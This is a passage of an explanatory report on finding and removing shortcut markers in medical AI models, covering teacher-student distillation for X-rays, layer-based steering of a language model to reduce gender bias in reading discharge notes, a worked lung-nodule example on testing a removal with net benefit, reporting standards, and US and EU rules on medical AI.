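Labelling a shortcut in every image can be impractical, and developers may not know all the shortcuts in a large collection. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) instead proposes training a small "teacher" network on images that someone has checked for shortcuts. A second network, the "student", learns from the large, unchecked collection. Training penalises the student for wrong diagnoses and for predictions that differ from the teacher's, including predictions read from the student's intermediate layers.

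In one experiment, the researchers added a small square to every training X-ray with a pneumothorax and to none of the others. They then tested the networks on images in which the square was equally common among ill and healthy patients.

| Network | AUC | Gap in detection between ill patients with and without the square (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.53 | 100 |
| Student with a clean teacher | 0.75 | 8 |
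| Trained without any squares | 0.76 | 2 |

The standard network detected every pneumothorax when the X-ray had a square and none when it didn't. The student had to learn from the teacher's intermediate layers, as its AUC was only 0.64 when it copied just the final output. The method worked less well when the shortcut was faint noise spread over the whole X-ray, which left a gap of 38 points.

The teacher in these tests used 20% of the training data. In a similar experiment, a teacher trained on only 56 skin images still reduced the bias, though by less. A teacher trained on X-rays from another hospital also helped, but needed more images.

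The people choosing the teacher's images have to check them thoroughly for conspicuous shortcuts. When the square appeared in the same place on just 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax images, the student's performance got noticeably worse. A square that changed position had little effect even at 15%. Nearly all the shortcuts in the study were artificial, so it remains uncertain how well a teacher would protect against scanner traces that people could not see when choosing its images.

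### Steering a language model

A language model that reads medical notes can have similar faults, and its user may not be able to retrain it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. When they changed a single word giving the patient's gender, the model's answer changed for 9.7% of notes about gout and 53.5% of notes about high blood pressure, although the medical evidence was the same.

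Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings did not help, as it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was worse and spoiled 47.5% of the correct answers. The researchers' own method looks at how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" at each of its layers, before it writes an answer. It compares an early layer with the last one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown substantially, the method pushes the model towards that answer.
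- If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The first rule can correct errors because the model sometimes favours the right answer internally but outputs a different one. Overall, the method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the correct ones wrong.

| Disease | Answers that changed with gender, before | After |
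|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Diabetes | 35.1% | 21.5% |
| High triglycerides | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| All 16 diseases | 25.1% | 21.5% |

The method does not target gender, so it can also act on shortcuts that nobody has identified. On another set of notes, it roughly halved the model's reliance on mentions of alcohol and smoking when judging drug use. But it left most of the gender problem in place overall and made it slightly worse for two diseases. Developers still need notes with known answers to choose the strength of the push. Sakib and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

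### Which methods need a named shortcut?

The methods make different demands on developers, both before the model goes into use and for each new patient.

| Method | Must developers name the shortcut? | What else they need | Is the shortcut's value needed for new patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data repair | Yes | The cause of the fault | Yes, if the repaired marker stays in the model |
| Editing a curve | Yes | An additive model and a view of the right shape | Not if its effect is set to zero |
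| Expert-weighted penalty | No | A list of sound markers | Yes, if the marker keeps any weight |
| Averaging out | Yes | The marker's value for training patients | No |
| Rebalancing or disentanglement | Yes | A shortcut label for every training image | No |
| Equal-prevalence correction | Yes | Shortcut labels for validation images | Yes |
| Clean teacher | Not for the full collection | A small set of checked images | No |
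| Steering | No | Access to the model's layers and some known answers | No |

A clinician who rejects a marker in a table has already named it, so developers can use any method suited to tables. Image models are harder to correct by naming a marker, because the network may switch to another shortcut, as happened with the knee X-rays. Methods that don't require a named marker offer some protection against this, but less control. A model trained with the penalty still uses any spurious marker that is useful enough, and a student model can learn any shortcuts that remain in its teacher's images.

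## How should a removal be tested and recorded?

Outsiders can't judge whether the COVID-19 and sepsis teams were right to remove markers, because the teams didn't publish results for models that kept them. The known failures suggest that teams should follow a stricter procedure when they remove markers.

### A procedure for a doubtful marker

1. State when and where the model will run and which decision it will inform. Reject any marker that staff would not know by then. The question about brain bleeds was medically relevant but would have failed this check.
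2. Ask people who know how the records were made what could produce the marker's association with the outcome, and whether that cause will also operate where the model is used. The oxygen ratio in Boston was medically sound, but the model used it largely as a sign of a breathing tube.
3. Ask several clinicians, separately and before they see the model's ranking, how much the marker changes the risk and why. Experts can usually explain a ranking once they have seen it, and a single expert can't reveal how much experts disagree.
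4. Decide in advance which results would justify removal. Otherwise the team can pick whichever measure supports the choice it already prefers.
5. Train the model with and without the marker, on the same patients and with the same settings. Check whether the other markers can predict the deleted one, because the new model may be able to reconstruct it.
6. Compare the two versions on held-out patients from the training hospital and on patients from at least one other hospital. Use the AUC, calibration, the errors in each important group of patients, and net benefit. Each can hide a fault that another reveals.
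7. Test the chosen version once, on patients who played no part in the earlier steps.

Net benefit puts detected cases and false alarms on a single scale. If n is the number of patients and t is the predicted risk at which doctors act, then:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A doctor who orders a test when a patient's risk reaches 10% accepts nine unnecessary tests to find one case, so each unnecessary test counts one-ninth as much as a detected case.

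### The scanner in a lung-nodule score

A lung nodule is a small spot on a CT scan that is usually harmless but can be cancer. A hypothetical hospital has records of 2,000 nodules, half scanned on scanner model A and half on model B. Of the nodules scanned on A, 25% were cancerous, compared with 5% on B. The hospital's risk score uses two markers, the scanner model and whether the nodule has a spiky edge. On either scanner, 60% of cancers and 10% of harmless nodules have a spiky edge. Doctors order further tests, such as a biopsy, when the predicted risk is 10% or more. The developers now want to offer the score to other hospitals.

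Both markers are available as soon as the scan is done, so neither leaks the outcome. A radiographer explains that scanner A is in the cancer clinic, where most patients already have suspicious symptoms. Other hospitals arrange their scanners differently, so the association probably won't hold there.

Another possible explanation is that scanner B blurred the edges of nodules. The meaning of a smooth edge would then depend on the scanner model, and deleting the scanner model from the score could do harm everywhere. But spiky edges were equally common on both scanners, both among cancers and among harmless nodules. This is evidence against blurring, but it isn't conclusive because only 50 of the cancers were scanned on B.

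Five clinicians then estimate, for each scanner, how many of 100 similar nodules would be cancer. Four give the same number for both scanners, but the fifth, who works in the cancer clinic, gives a higher number for A. A majority vote would reject the scanner as a marker. That is right for other hospitals, but only the fifth clinician knows why the marker works at this one.

The team first decides that it will remove the scanner variable if doing so raises net benefit at a second hospital without lowering it for patients scanned on either machine. It then trains the model with and without that variable.

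| Scanner | Edge of nodule | Predicted risk with scanner marker | Predicted risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spiky | 66.7% | 51.4% |
| A | Smooth | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| B | Spiky | 24.0% | 51.4% |
| B | Smooth | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The edge predicts the scanner with an AUC of only 0.55, so the second version can't reconstruct the deleted marker. It might have been able to if the score had also included image slice thickness, which can differ between scanners.

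The second hospital owns both scanner models and uses whichever is free. It has scanned 2,000 nodules, half on each model, and 10% of each half are cancer.

| Measure | Training hospital, with scanner | Training hospital, without | Second hospital, with scanner | Second hospital, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average predicted risk on A (actual risk) | 25% (25%) | 17% (25%) | 21% (10%) | 14% (10%) |
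| Average predicted risk on B (actual risk) | 5% (5%) | 13% (5%) | 6% (10%) | 14% (10%) |
| Cancers missed | 20 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| False alarms | 845 of 1,700 | 170 of 1,700 | 990 of 1,800 | 180 of 1,800 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 93 | 81 | 25 | 50 |

The team removes the scanner marker because net benefit at the second hospital is higher without it. The version with the marker flags every patient on scanner A for further tests, since even a smooth nodule there gets a risk of 12.9%. That produces 900 false alarms for 100 cancers, a net benefit of zero, which is no better than testing nobody. Without the marker, the net benefit for these patients is 50 per 1,000. For patients on scanner B, the two versions flag the same people. Overall, removing the marker raises net benefit by 25 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 32. A team that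 looked only at the AUC would have kept the marker, because the AUC is higher with it at the training hospital and no lower at the second.

The removal doubles missed cancers at the second hospital from 40 to 80 but avoids 810 false alarms, or about 20 for each extra cancer missed. Doctors who act at a 10% risk would accept one extra missed cancer to avoid only nine false alarms. If the clinicians find 80 missed cancers intolerable, their real threshold is below 10%, and they should repeat the comparison with a lower one.

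Without the scanner as an input, the model also predicts risks that are too high at the second hospital, because cancer is rarer there. Correcting the average predicted risk would lower the prediction for a smooth nodule to 4.7%, and the same patients would still be flagged.

The training hospital has a reason to keep its own version, because it has the higher net benefit as long as scanner A stays in the cancer clinic. Replacing the scanner marker with a marker for referral to that clinic would be better still, because moving a scanner then wouldn't make the score less accurate.

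Finally, the team tests the version without the scanner at a third hospital, where 80 of 1,000 nodules are cancer. Its net benefit there is 38 per 1,000. This is the figure to publish as the final test result, because the team had already used the second hospital's data to choose the version.

### How repeated pruning inflates the result

The scanner team compared two versions. A team that removes five of 30 markers one at a time, testing every possible removal at each step and keeping the best version, will compare 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 versions. If it scores them all on the same test patients, some will do well by luck.

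Suppose every version has a true accuracy of 80%, the test set has 250 patients, and the team reports the highest score it has seen. The standard error of one measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250), or about 2.5 percentage points.

| Versions compared | Expected best score if the scores are independent | Expected best score if their correlation is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 81.5% |
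| 10 | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| 50 | 85.7% | 82.8% |

The last column is more realistic, because versions that share most of their markers tend to make the same mistakes. Even in that column, testing 20 versions adds more than two points without any real improvement. Several of the accuracy changes in the COVID-19 ablation study were smaller than that.

The same thing can happen without an automatic search if clinicians see the test score after each round, as HACHI's reviewers could.

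Developers can avoid this by choosing the markers through cross-validation within the training data. They must repeat the whole selection, including the attribution ranking, in every split. Clinicians can't be expected to review a new ranking for each split, which is another reason to collect their verdicts at the start and reuse them in every split.

### What reporting and appraisal standards ask

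*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reports on clinical prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should explain how they chose the initial markers and whether they discarded any before building the model. They should define each marker, including how and when staff measured it, and describe every step of model building. They should also report how the test data differ from the training data in setting, patients, outcome and markers, which might reveal a scanner problem.

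The checklist covers what a team reports, not whether its decisions were sound. A team could comply with the items on choosing markers by stating that a clinician had rejected three of them, without reporting how the model performed with those three included.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging a model's quality and the risk of bias in its evaluation. Its 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation cover the participants and data sources, the markers, the outcome and the analysis. The 2019 version already included a question on whether every marker would be available when the model was used. Answering it for the COVID-19 models would have shown that length of stay was not.

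A useful record of a removal would go further than either standard. It would include the verdict and reason each clinician gave before there were any results, the model's performance with and without the marker, and the number of versions the team compared. It would also list what should prompt the team to reconsider the decision. For the training hospital's own nodule score, that would be any plan to move scanner A.

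### What the law requires

Reporting standards are voluntary unless a journal requires them for publication. The main American and European rules on medical AI combine binding requirements with advice, and none of those described below requires developers to remove a particular marker.

| Rule or guidance | Who it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on patient care decision support tools (Section 1557) | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Binding |
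| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Device makers | Final, but only advice |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Device makers | Draft advice |
| EU permission to use sensitive data to check for bias | Developers and users of AI systems | In force, optional |
| EU data and bias duties for high-risk medical devices | Device makers | Binding from 2 August 2028 |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule that implements it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), covers any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, so it applies to a points score on paper as well as to a neural network. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin,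 sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties took effect in May 2025. The civil rights office at HHS, the American health department, has explained in a letter that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps.

The model of scanner is not on that list of traits, but a nodule score that also used the patient's age would fall under both duties, even if nobody disputed the use of age. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a tool after race is removed, because it covers every decision support tool, including one whose other markers act as proxies for race.

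In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling did not strike down the section on decision support tools, and the remaining provisions are in force (Federal Register, 2026).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Its most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft from January 2025, marked as non-binding and not for implementation. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users. The FDA's device centre has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which ranks below its A-list.

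The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but non-binding guidance. In such a plan, a maker describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. A maker that expects to remove markers after clinicians' reviews could therefore include its comparison and decision rule in the plan. Without a plan, a retrained model may need a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

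The European Union's AI Act classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 will require the makers of these devices to look for biases in their data that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must also reflect the setting where the system will be used. This requirement would be the hardest for the nodule score with its scanner marker to meet.

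The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date applies to medical devices. A device model already on the market by then does not have to meet the new duties until its design changes significantly. Deleting an influential marker and retraining might count as such a change, so a maker with doubts about a marker has a reason to resolve them before that date.

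The same regulation already lets developers use specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough, but its conditions affect how they can test a removal. Developers may not give anyone else access to the data, so an outside hospital may have to calculate the errors for each ethnic group itself. They must also erase the data once they have corrected the bias, so they should check whether ethnicity can be reconstructed from other markers, and finish the subgroup comparisons, before treating the correction as complete.

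The European duties could still change before they take effect. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. A separate proposed reform of device law would remove medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later applied specific ones to them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

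The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, objected that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).
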